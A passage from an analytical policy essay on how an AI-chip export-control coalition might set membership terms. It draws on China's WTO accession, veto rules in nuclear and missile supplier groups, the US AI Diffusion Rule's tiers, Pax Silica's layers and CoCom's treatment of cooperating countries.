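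The longest argument has been over treating China as a non-market economy. A company is dumping when it sells a product abroad for less than it charges at home, and the importing country can add a duty to make up the difference. Suppose a Chinese factory sells a bicycle for $100 in China and $95 in Europe. The dumping margin is 5 / 95, or about 5%. But European officials might reject the Chinese price because the state influences the cost of steel and loans. If they use a price of $140 from another country instead, the margin becomes 45 / 95, or about 47%.

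China's accession protocol let importing countries use prices from outside China whenever Chinese producers could not show that market conditions prevailed in their industry. That provision expired after 15 years, in December 2016, but the negotiators had not made clear what would happen next. China argued that importers then had to use Chinese prices. The United States and the EU disagreed, because only one subparagraph had expired and the text around it remained. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession* had already argued that nothing in the wording automatically made China a market economy. China brought a case against the EU, then suspended it in 2019, and the judges never published a ruling.

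### Whether China kept its word

The US-China Business Council's *WTO Accession, Globalization, and a Changing China* reports that China's government modified more than 2,300 national laws and regulations, and that authorities modified or cancelled 190,000 local ones. China has long maintained that it had met all its accession commitments by 2010. The US government concluded in January 2018 that supporting China's entry on these terms had been a mistake, because they had not produced an open market economy.

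The two governments were partly judging different things. China's record is better on promises that were specific enough to test. In 2004 the United States complained that China gave its own chipmakers tax rebates that it denied to imported chips, and China agreed to stop. After the ruling on rare earths, it dropped the export taxes. But no protocol could list every way a state can favour its companies, such as by giving them cheap loans or informally pressing a foreign investor to share technology. Other members expected China's whole economic system to change, but much of what they expected was never in the text.

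An AI coalition could easily repeat this mistake. If its terms required members to pass a re-export law but did not mention enforcement, a member that ignored smuggling would not have broken the terms.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell which members keep their promises. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, wanted to measure how closely each new member had followed its commitments but found no suitable source. The WTO's regular policy reviews mostly explain a country's policies and do not check them against its commitments.

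### Whether demanding terms pay off

Tang and Wei studied whether reform commitments help the country that makes them. They compared changes in growth between developing countries that joined GATT or the WTO from 1990 to 2001 and others that did not join in those years.

Until the end of 1994, former colonies of GATT members could join with little more than a notification, and existing members could not demand reforms from them. Eighteen countries in the study joined this way, while another 25 had to negotiate. Of the 25 negotiators, 18 (72%) grew faster after joining than before, compared with 8 of the 17 former colonies with enough data (47%). Tang and Wei estimated that the negotiators' growth stayed higher for about five years and left their economies permanently 20% larger.

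Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, argued that the more a country has to change to join, the more it benefits. They found that countries that went through rigorous accessions increased their trade, particularly in the first years of membership, while those that did little or nothing to join saw no increase.

Brotto and colleagues studied economic growth during the talks themselves, using data on 150 economies from 1951 to 2019. They measured an applicant's progress by the share of its eventual total of questions that it had answered by a given year. On average, negotiating was associated with annual growth 1.5 percentage points higher. The result held up in several further tests but is imprecise, as the 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from just below zero to about 3.2 points.

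As with the EU, the countries that accept demanding terms may be the ones that would have reformed anyway. Even then, the commitment could stop later governments from reversing the reforms. In November 2026 Ethiopia's trade minister told the country's WTO working party that membership would be a legally binding anchor for her government's reforms, "guarding against policy reversal" (WTO, 2026).

In Tang and Wei's data, growth rose for a few years after a country applied, faded, and then rose again as accession approached. This is a good reply to the objection that applying merely reveals a reformist government, which would not explain the second rise. Applicants also do not fully control when they join. Mexico was the last working party member to settle with China, so the timing of China's entry depended partly on Mexico. Correcting statistically for which countries choose to join made little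 difference to the results.

But their comparison has two weaknesses. Most of the former colonies already had nearly all of GATT's benefits informally, so formal membership would have changed little for them on any terms. And 14 of the 25 negotiators were moving away from central planning, and many of these were signing agreements with the EU at about the same time. In Brotto and colleagues' figures, income per person in later WTO members fell by about 2% a year in the five years before they applied and grew by about 3% a year in the five years after. This pattern looks a lot like recovery from the collapse of communism. Tang and Wei found faster growth among the other negotiators too, but it was statistically clear only in the first two years.

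Demanding accessions seem very likely to change laws, as in Comoros, and some of those changes seem fairly likely to help growth. The 20% figure is much less certain.

An AI coalition should be even more careful with this evidence. Ending a rice monopoly can make a country's own food cheaper, so a reform that foreigners demanded may also benefit the country that makes it. A law against chip smuggling mostly protects other countries, so a government that adopts one needs a reward from the coalition.

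### Who gets in, and on what terms

Existing members ask less of the least developed countries. Brotto and colleagues found that these countries made an average of 27 commitments, compared with 46 for other entrants. The gap might reflect leniency, or it might reflect exporters' weaker interest in small, poor markets. Later entrants have also faced greater demands, as in the sequential admission described earlier. In the part of the study's sample with full data, countries that joined by 2000 made an average of 25 commitments, and those that joined later made 51.

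Davis and Wilf, in *Joining the Club*, analysed how long countries waited before applying and how long their negotiations took, and argue that political ties explain membership better than the gains from trade do. Because the rules leave so much to the members' discretion, governments can recruit countries, including some that are not yet free traders, for foreign policy reasons. Davis extended the argument to other international organisations in her book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023).

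If alliances influence admission to the World Trade Organization, a coalition's published entry conditions may reveal less about it than its members' alliances do. That influence would also make the growth studies harder to interpret, since a country with powerful allies may receive aid and investment unrelated to its commitments.

### Tailored or uniform terms

Tailored terms let a coalition's founder ask each country for what it can usefully provide. Singapore and Paraguay, for example, have both signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Singapore has no minerals to offer, but customer screening and customs checks there could stop a lot of chip diversion. Paraguay could be asked for minerals instead, since it has too few chips to justify a large inspectorate.

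Negotiated entry makes favouritism easy. A founder could call a friend's weak customs service adequate and find the same weakness unacceptable in a country it distrusts. Before China joined the WTO, some members warned that asking more of newcomers would create "two classes of Members". Others replied that existing members were still adding to their own commitments, which complicated the comparison. The complaint is strongest when a founder demands something it does not do itself.

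Qin distinguishes between WTO members' market access obligations and the rules of conduct. Market access obligations, such as how far a country must cut its tariff on cars, have always differed from member to member. The rules of conduct were supposed to be the same for everyone, partly because GATT had become confusing when different countries followed different rules. Qin objects to China's accession protocol because it created rules of conduct for a single member.

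An AI coalition could likewise negotiate each member's contribution separately while applying the same rules to all members. Paraguay might promise to supply minerals and Singapore to share customs records, and each promise would be public and open to all members on equal terms. An offer to sell lithium to American firms would then cover Japanese and Korean firms too.

The common rules could still affect countries differently if they depended on circumstances. For example, a rule could require every member with more than 10,000 advanced chips to screen data-centre customers. Paraguay would be exempt today, but if its cheap electricity attracted large data centres, the rule would apply without a new negotiation. The founders could set the threshold to exempt an ally with 9,000 chips, but they would at least have to defend the number in public, and the ally would lose its exemption once it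 had more than 10,000.

A threshold cannot deal with a country that has a record of smuggling, so members may reasonably want extra inspections there. They could make those inspections temporary, for example until the country has gone three years without an unexplained loss. The text should also state that only the ordinary rules apply afterwards, which would avoid the argument that China and its trading partners have had since 2016.

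## Membership criteria and vetoes in nuclear and missile supplier groups

Supplier regimes are informal groups of exporting states that agree on common controls for sensitive goods. They are probably the closest precedents for a chip coalition. All four main regimes publish criteria for new members, but each lets any existing member block a country that meets all of them.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material and equipment, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the Australia Group covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Members of each regime agree on a list of goods and control exports of them under their own laws. They also tell one another about sales they have refused, so that a buyer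 refused by one supplier cannot simply go to another. For example, MTCR members have to consult one another before considering a sale that one of them has refused.

### Criteria that give no right to enter

| Regime | Members | Main written criteria | Decision rule | Last admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | Can supply or tranship listed goods; follows the guidelines; has export-control laws; belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent | Consensus | Serbia, 2013 |
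| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 | Would strengthen non-proliferation; has a lasting commitment to it; enforces effective export controls | Consensus | India, 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | Makes or exports arms or industrial equipment; uses the control lists; has sound non-proliferation policies and effective export controls | Consensus | India, 2017 |
| Australia Group | 43, including the EU | Belongs to the biological and chemical weapons conventions; makes, exports or tranships listed goods; punishes violations | Consensus | India, 2018 |

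The wording of these criteria leaves members a lot of freedom in deciding whom to admit. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page calls them "factors taken into account", and MTCR's *Membership* page lists what partners "tend to consider". In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) compilation, a summary from 1998 lists things a state "must" do to be admitted, but the founding text treats much the same list as factors that indicate whether a state can contribute. The founding text also requires consensus, so a state that meets every criterion still needs every member's agreement.

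The Australia Group is stricter in that a candidate must meet every criterion, but members still decide by consensus. One criterion is that the candidate agree to take part in a way that makes the group more effective, and a member could dispute whether almost any candidate meets it.

A single member can keep a country out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, even if the other 47 want to admit it. A country that makes valves for nuclear reactors could be a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admit international inspectors and have a good export-control law, and still be kept out because one member wanted more discussion. It could not appeal, and it might never learn the real reason.

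Sensible arguments support this discretion. A new member receives confidential reports on refused sales, which can reveal who is trying to buy what and how the exporting government found out. A country might have excellent laws and still have officials who would pass those reports to a smuggler. The MTCR therefore sends teams from four partner countries to an applicant's capital. A partner may also have intelligence about the applicant that it cannot share.

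Admissions have become rare. The nuclear group took in ten countries from 2000 to 2005 and has taken in only three since. The Swedish research institute SIPRI (2022) found that the MTCR had largely stopped growing since the early 2000s and that its partners seemed deadlocked over new members. India's applications show how much vetoes can matter, though admissions may also have slowed because most of the big exporters had already joined.

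### India gets the trade before the seat

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and supplier countries responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the treaty recognises only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, India could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons.

The group's guidelines also made it very hard for India to buy nuclear goods. Suppliers could generally sell reactors and fuel to a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. A country with a weapons programme cannot accept that condition without ending the programme.

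In 2008 the United States proposed an exception. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 members, adopted it by consensus after a three-day meeting in Vienna, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The peace organisation WILPF accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had openly opposed the deal.

*India NSG Exemption* (2008) summarises the terms of India's exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group rules. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under international inspection. It also promised not to transfer technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and to bring its export controls into line with the group's. In return, members could sell it nuclear goods for use in the inspected facilities. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*,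 Singh (2008) welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream".

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver gave India most of the commercial benefits of good standing with the group without making it a member. The group's chair was to consult India about changes to the guidelines, but India had no vote and could not stop the members in 2011 from restricting enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A vote and full member status were still worth having, but they were much less valuable than access to uranium and reactors, and they were nearly all the group had left to offer India in return for further concessions.

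The group probably gave up very little leverage over the treaty itself, since 34 years of restrictions had not persuaded India to disarm. It may have lost more leverage over demands that India could have accepted, such as a binding promise not to test again. India only continued its voluntary moratorium on testing, and Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) points out that the text does not mention future tests directly. Members can call a meeting if they think circumstances require one, and each government can decide for itself whether to stop trading.

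An AI coalition would give up its leverage in the same way if it granted a country generous chip access before deciding that members should screen data-centre customers.

### China, Pakistan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016. The members met in Seoul the following month and did not decide on the application, but agreed to keep discussing how countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty might take part, as World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported. China's negotiator, Wang Qun, argued that treaty membership was one of five criteria the whole group had set, according to Business Standard's *China doesn't budge, no NSG for India*.

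China's objection has a real basis, because the treaty is among the published factors for membership and the group exists largely to support it. If the group admitted a country that built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, others might conclude that they could do the same and eventually be admitted. China has also applied the argument to Pakistan, its close partner.

But the group has been flexible before. France was a founding member but did not join the treaty until 1992. Brazil entered the group in 1996, two years before it joined the treaty, although it already belonged to a regional treaty that the group accepts as an alternative. China itself went along with the 2008 waiver. Since joining the group in 2004, China has also built reactors in Pakistan, another country outside the treaty, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

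India and China fought a war in 1962 and still dispute their border, so China had reasons to keep India out that were unrelated to the treaty. The treaty criterion gave China a justification it could state publicly. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much each motive matters, and the effect on India is the same either way. A government that wants to block a rival for strategic reasons can cite the same criterion as one that sincerely cares about it.

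Pakistan applied about a week after India. Its non-proliferation case was weaker because a network run by one of its leading nuclear scientists, A. Q. Khan, had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. China wanted the group to agree on a formula for all countries outside the treaty before considering any individually. This tied India's application to Pakistan's, much as the EU tied Moldova's to Ukraine's.

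Pakistan also had reason to worry about the order of entry, since India could veto its application if India got in first. In late 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, drafted a list of commitments for such applicants. It included an understanding that any applicant that joined would not block the others. The members did not adopt the draft.

Some European states, as well as China, have been obstacles to India's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and both India and Pakistan remain outside it. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, an opinion piece in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, named Switzerland and Austria among the countries that held back in 2016 and argued that the United States had less leverage than in 2008. CAPSS's *India’s Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, an Indian analysis from January 2026, still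 lists opposition from China and some European states. In June 2026, Slovakia reaffirmed only a "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*.

### India and the other three regimes

India had much more success with the MTCR, where China had no vote. It applied in 2015, and press reports at the time attributed its initial failure to Italy. Two Italian marines guarding a tanker had shot dead two Indian fishermen off Kerala in 2012, and India was still holding one of the marines when the regime's members met in October 2015. India's Supreme Court let him go home in late May 2016. India became the regime's 35th member on 27 June (Sputnik 2016), three days after the Seoul meeting ended.

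The MTCR's discussions are confidential, so the link between the marines and the veto rests on press accounts and the timing. If the accounts are right, Italy dropped its veto because it got what it wanted in an unrelated case, not because India's missile exports had become any safer between October and June.

India then entered the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. The Australia Group requires its members to belong to the chemical and biological weapons conventions, which India had already joined. Wassenaar's members admitted India even though their list of factors includes adherence to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has not signed. That missing signature has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for ten years.

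China belongs to only one of the four regimes, and it is the only one India has failed to enter. China's absence from the other three does not entirely explain why India could join them, because the treaty is central to nuclear trade but only one consideration among many for an arms-export group.

China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the United States in particular doubted that it had stopped its companies from selling missile technology to countries such as Iran. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* page, last updated in April 2026, still describes the application as under review. China has agreed to apply the regime's guidelines but has no part in its decisions. India is now a member and can veto China's entry, while China can veto India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

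Disputes unrelated to export controls can keep a country out for years. Cyprus is the only EU country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Turkey, which does not recognise the Cypriot government, has reportedly blocked it for years. Both countries have belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2000, so Cyprus's export controls are unlikely to be the main problem.

### How the odds fall as members join

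In the EU example, the risk of a veto grew with the number of unanimous decisions. Here there is only one decision, but the risk grows with the number of members who can block it. If each of n members independently objects with probability r, a qualified candidate gets in with probability

P = (1 − r)ⁿ

With 27 members, one more than Pax Silica has now, and a 3% chance that each objects, the result is

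0.97²⁷ ≈ 0.44

So the candidate has about a 44% chance of entry, even though every single member is 97% likely to accept it. A coalition could also use consensus minus one, under which a lone objection does not count. The candidate would then get in with either no objections or exactly one:

0.97²⁷ + 27 × 0.03 × 0.97²⁶ ≈ 0.81

| Members | Chance of entry by consensus | Chance of entry by consensus minus one |
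|---|---|---|
| 7 (Pax Silica at its founding) | 81% | 98% |
| 27 | 44% | 81% |
| 35 (the MTCR) | 34% | 72% |
| 48 (the nuclear group) | 23% | 58% |

The 3% figure is invented, and it is unrealistic to assume that members decide independently. Allies tend to vote together. If the 27 members formed five blocs that each voted as one, and each bloc had a 3% chance of objecting, the candidate would have an 86% chance of entry by consensus. Governments also respond to pressure, as the six reluctant governments apparently did in 2008. A government with mild doubts can keep quiet when it knows another member will object, so the number of open objections may understate the opposition.

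The chance of an objection depends heavily on the applicant. Switzerland would have few opponents in most coalitions, while India has one determined opponent in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Switzerland's chance of admission is close to 100% and India's is zero, so an average of 44% is inaccurate for both.

If the nuclear group's members made a fresh decision each year at the odds in the table, a candidate would have about a 93% chance of getting in within ten years. India is still outside after ten years, which suggests the same governments have been objecting for the same reasons. Waiting helps a candidate only if something changes for the government blocking it, as happened with Italy.

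The calculation is more useful as a warning about growth. Each new member of a consensus body adds another possible veto, including over any country it has a dispute with. A coalition that expects to grow from seven members to 40 should choose its voting rule while it is still small, because changing the rule later would probably require the agreement of every member that benefits from it.

### Choosing a rule for an AI coalition

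| Rule | What can stop a qualified candidate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | One member | Rivalries and unrelated disputes |
| Consensus minus one | Two members | A hostile member needs only one friend |
| Two-thirds majority | Ten of 27 members | The few members that know of a problem can lose the vote |
| Invitation by a lead state | The lead state | Everyone depends on one government's judgement |

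Admission by consensus appeals to founders because none of them has to share secrets with a country it distrusts. But consensus usually covers the group's other decisions too, so each new member also gains a veto over those. Russia has used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement to hold up changes to the control lists. A coalition on AI chips would have to update its lists at least as often, so it would be risky to give every member a veto over all decisions in order to let each one control admission.

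Consensus minus one would have overcome Italy's objection to India joining the missile group, if no other member shared it. It would not have secured India's entry to the nuclear group, because at least one other government seems to have shared China's position. The rule works best against objections over side issues that matter to only one country.

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* page discusses letting the MTCR make some decisions by a simple or two-thirds majority, because one state can hold up new members for political reasons. In the 27-member example, a two-thirds rule would make entry virtually certain, but it would also make it easier for an unreliable state to get in. Suppose three members have intelligence that an applicant's customs service takes bribes from chip smugglers, but they cannot reveal their sources. Any one of them could block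 the applicant under consensus, but the other 24 could admit it under a majority rule.

That danger is smaller than it looks, because admitting a country doesn't have to oblige members to sell to it. In Wassenaar, each government decides for itself whether to permit an export, whether to a member or a non-member. The Netherlands could be outvoted on admitting a country to an AI coalition and still refuse to license exports of ASML's machines to it. The Netherlands would have more reason to worry about the new member seeing confidential reports, so a coalition that used majority voting might let members withhold the most sensitive ones from a newcomer for its first few years.

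Invitation by a lead state, as in Pax Silica, is the fastest of the four ways to admit members. No third country could hold up India's entry in 2026 over a border dispute or a criminal case. But the United States has disputes of its own, and the other members can't admit a country it dislikes or keep out one they distrust. A lead state can be influential without this much control. Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025), but it cannot admit anyone on its own.

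For a coalition that controls chips, a two-thirds majority with national control of licences is probably the best of these options. The coalition could also require members to explain any objection in writing and connect it to a published criterion. Italy would have struggled to do that with the marines, but China could easily have cited the treaty, which was on the list. The criteria therefore need as much care as the voting rule.

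A country can pass a re-export law or train more inspectors, but it cannot change whether it tested a bomb before 1967. If an AI coalition admitted only states that had trained a frontier model by a certain date, or recognised only those states' right to train one, it would create the same kind of permanent outsider. Before adopting a condition, the founders could ask what each likely applicant would have to do to meet it. If an applicant could not meet it in any way it would ever accept, the founders should at least know that they are excluding that country.

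## Observers, adherents and tiers of access

A 2008 waiver let India take part in nuclear trade without joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A coalition can make such partial arrangements into formal tiers, so that a country that cannot or will not accept every duty can take on some duties in return for some of the benefits. The founder can then include that country without weakening the terms for everyone.

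### Ladders and fixed rankings

The rules for graduated membership need to specify the duties and benefits of each rank, what a state must do to move up, who decides whether it has done so, and whether it can lose its rank later.

Ranks form a ladder if a state can earn a higher one by passing a published test, and a fixed ranking if the founder assigns them and publishes no test. A state's place in a fixed ranking may still change, but its government doesn't know what would raise it, so it has little reason to pass a law or hire inspectors.

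Tiered membership can also help a founder tell reliable states from unreliable ones. In the earlier example with perfect monitoring, entry was worth 8, and complying reduced a reliable state's payoff by 3 and a chip reseller's by 9, so the reseller stayed out. Suppose the founder adds a lower rank that is worth 3, requires no inspections and brings no chips. The reliable state still prefers full membership, which leaves it with 8 − 3 = 5. The reseller takes the lower rank. The founder can still tell the two apart, and it gains regular contact with a government that it might later persuade to stop reselling chips.

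A lower tier fails to separate reliable states from unreliable ones if it is too attractive. If full membership is worth 5 to a reliable state and the lower tier is worth 6, the reliable state will choose the lower tier too. Early benefits can slow EU candidates' progress toward membership for the same reason. The lower tier should also offer benefits that are hard to misuse, such as training or a place in technical meetings.

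### The Diffusion Rule's three tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was close to a fixed ranking. Its top tier consisted of 18 countries besides the United States. Companies there could receive advanced chips under a licence exception, but only if their headquarters and any parent company were also in the group, according to Mondaq. A Polish company with a data centre in Berlin would not have qualified. The bottom tier, which included China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, could get almost none of these chips. Every other country was in the middle tier.

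Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle tier rather than the favoured one, as were 17 of the EU's 27. Lennart Heim of RAND told ChinaTalk that the favoured countries were mostly NATO allies.

A middle-tier country could receive chips with a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. At the H100's 15,832 TPP, that is

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

BIS would generally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each customer did not count towards the cap.

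Large data-centre companies could also get round the cap through the "validated end user" status described earlier. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg distinguishes two versions. Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could apply for a universal authorisation to build almost anywhere. Companies from other countries not under embargo could apply for a national authorisation, which covered specified locations.

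Companies could gain access beyond a country's national cap by qualifying for universal or national status. A company with universal status could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, so an American cloud company with a million H100s could have installed 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's entire national cap. A Polish company with national status could have installed about 320,000 by the end of 2027 if it met the security terms.

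The rule offered governments much less. A middle-tier government could double its country's cap, from roughly 50,000 chips to 100,000, by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its export controls, energy policy and technology security with American policy. This would have helped only countries that wanted more than about 50,000 chips. The rule set no criteria for joining the 18 countries in the top tier.

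Poland protested and sought the European Commission's support. It was spending a larger share of its income on defence than any other NATO member, and it was unclear what more it could do to show that it was a close ally. Two European commissioners said on the day of the announcement that they were concerned about limits on selected EU countries, and that selling chips to the whole EU without restriction was in America's own interest. They also had a practical reason to object, since goods normally move freely inside the EU, but a company sending servers from Dresden to Wrocław might now have needed American permission.

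Switzerland was also in the middle tier, and Swiss officials raised this with Washington. The country's main research supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, about a fifth of the three-year cap. Switzerland could have built another one under the cap, but the limit made it harder for Swiss companies to promise customers that they could keep expanding.

### For and against the ranking

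Defenders of the rule argued, reasonably, that it would make export controls easier to administer. Heim told ChinaTalk that under the previous rules Microsoft needed a licence for every shipment to a data centre in the UAE, whereas universal status would cover its sites around the world. Officials could then spend their time on the biggest data centres. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, added that BIS had little capacity for enforcement and did not know where all the chips were, which made it very hard to find diversion by checking data centres. He thought that only a scheme like this one, or controls built into the chips, would let BIS see where all of them went.

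The historian Chris Miller suggested in the same discussion that the Diffusion Rule might be less of a break from earlier policy than it looked. The United States already treated some countries as off limits, some as safe and others as needing a licence, and the rule extended that classification to the whole world.

Ranking every country requires a stronger justification than restricting a few suspect ones, because every government can see who ranks above it. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier country that searched every suspicious container had the same basic cap as one that searched none, and American cloud companies could expand in both. Governments could easily conclude that the ranking rewarded friendship with Washington and protected American business, regardless of its effect on security.

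The Diffusion Rule might also have pushed buyers towards Chinese chips. BIS tried to discourage that in May 2025 by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating American export law, Mondaq reports. If the rule had stayed in force alongside that warning, a middle-tier country would have had good reason to resent both the cap on American chips and the legal risk of using the main Chinese alternative.

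None of these arguments was properly tested, because the United States never enforced the rule. The main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. Shortly before then, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*, by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, reports that BIS cited the burden on industry and diplomatic tension with countries relegated to "second-tier" status.

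The regulations stayed on the books until the new chip rule formally rescinded them on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restored the older licence requirements for certain groups of countries and added the five countries discussed earlier. The new ranking is shorter and has no caps, but there is still no published way for a country to move up.

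### The layers of Pax Silica

Pax Silica has four layers, none of which appears to have a written test for moving to the next.

| Layer | Participants | Commitments | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers and guests | Taiwan, Estonia and reportedly Canada | None published for observers as such | A place at meetings |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Regulation that favours innovation; cooperation on research, investment and supply chains | A promise to expand access to compute, with no amounts |
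| Pax Silica Declaration | 26 | Cooperation on supply chains and on protecting sensitive technologies | Standing as a trusted partner; help with buying American AI products |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Shared definitions of what to protect; working groups | A part in shaping later rules |

The lowest layer is the hardest to define. TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reports that Taiwan attended the June 2026 summit as a non-signatory. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, still counts Taiwan as part of the grouping, and notes that critics fault the grouping for excluding Canada. A state can also be in two layers at once. Estonia joined as an observer in June and also backed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to Mussa's *Эстония присоединилась к возглавляемой США инициативе Pax Silica* (2026).

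Taiwan is important to AI because TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips, but it has only observer status. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so its signature might cause diplomatic trouble for the other signatories. Observer status lets it take part without raising the question of statehood. This is a sensible use of a lower tier, but Taiwan could not reach a higher one through domestic reform.

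The AI Opportunity Statement commits its signatories to a general policy direction. They promised to take advantage of AI's opportunities, favour regulation that helps innovation and mobilise the private sector, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that they also agreed to explore jointly exporting complete sets of AI technology and to make cross-border venture capital easier. Helberg presented the text as an alternative to approaching AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). If the coalition later wanted to make safety testing a condition for moving up a tier, some governments could fairly say that they had signed up for lighter regulation.

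A state that has signed only the Statement would struggle to work out what it would gain by signing the Declaration. Pax Pass, for example, is for "Pax partners", and it is unclear whether that term covers countries that have signed only the Statement. Some states have still moved to a higher tier. The Netherlands and the EU attended the first summit without signing and had signed by June 2026, apparently without passing a test. Paraguay has signed since.

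### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the seven original signatories, plus India, Qatar and the UAE, which joined early in 2026. Germany and the Netherlands did not sign, although the Netherlands is home to ASML. Signing seems to have depended more on how early a government joined than on how much it contributes.

The text defines what members should protect more clearly than the first Declaration does. In Tulsa Today's reproduction of it, "sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, energy systems and networks on which AI supply chains depend. VOA (2026) describes the result as a shared security framework.

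The definitions are still broad enough for each government to apply as it likes. Washington might consider the advantage from a shipment of 500 older AI chips "meaningful", while Doha might consider it trivial. The ten also did not agree on a name for the technology. The text uses the term "super intelligence", with a footnote stating that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

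Most of the practical content will have to come from the working groups. The State Department proposed five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- AI adoption in important sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The last two could plausibly produce a chip security standard or common rules for customs records. If so, the ten would be starting small, as Downs and colleagues recommended. But a group that includes chip designers, energy exporters and a major shipping hub may not agree on strict rules. The Declaration does not say how another state could sign it or join a group, and no further signatories appear to have been announced by early December.

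The top layer does not bring the best access to chips. BIS's press release on the November chip rule is dated 15 November, the day of the San Francisco signing. The rule put Singapore, a signatory, on its list of risky destinations, and it also affected Israel, a founding member that has signed everything. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. According to Holland & Knight, designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, but those headquartered in Taiwan, an observer, can.

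The two American rankings, Pax Silica's and the Diffusion Rule's, have different aims. Five of the San Francisco signatories (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. Pax Silica ranks countries mainly by their willingness to work with Washington and what they can contribute, while licensing officials also have to consider where chips might leak, so an excellent partner can still be a risky destination. If Washington wants its partners to become safer destinations, it has to connect the two rankings at some point.

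### How CoCom rewarded countries outside it

The United States made that connection during the Cold War. Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members were most of NATO plus Japan, and later Australia. Neutral countries such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland could not easily join an anti-Soviet committee, but their companies bought Western computers, which could then reach the Soviet bloc. In 1983 Swedish customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer bound for the Soviet Union.

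In 1985 Congress amended section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act to reward countries outside CoCom for cooperating. If such a country agreed to export restrictions comparable in practice to CoCom's, the Commerce Department had to treat exports to it the same way as exports to members. The country could receive this treatment without joining CoCom or being approved by a vote of its members.

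A system of certificates did much of the checking. Suppose a Swiss company wanted an American computer:

1. The company asked the Swiss government for an import certificate and promised to bring the computer to Switzerland.
2. The government issued the certificate, and the company undertook not to send the computer elsewhere without permission.
3. The American exporter used the certificate to support its licence application.
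4. Swiss customs could confirm that the computer had arrived.

Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland eventually gained cooperating-country status. Austria had tightened its trade law at the end of 1984, and Sweden introduced controls on re-exports of foreign high technology in 1986. It is hard to say how much the prospect of this status influenced these changes, because Washington had also threatened to restrict sales to countries that let technology through, and both governments had a lot to lose by refusing.

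Section 5(k) still had most of what a ladder of access tiers needs. The test concerned export controls, which a government can change, and the benefit was what mattered most to importers. The word "comparable" left American officials some discretion, and cooperating countries had no vote on the lists they followed. A neutral government might have preferred having no vote, since it could then describe the controls as its own policy.

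Forty years later, the Diffusion Rule put Sweden, Finland and Ireland in its top tier and Austria and Switzerland in its middle tier. The rule did not specify what, if anything, Austria could have done to join the top tier.

### Adherents to the missile regime

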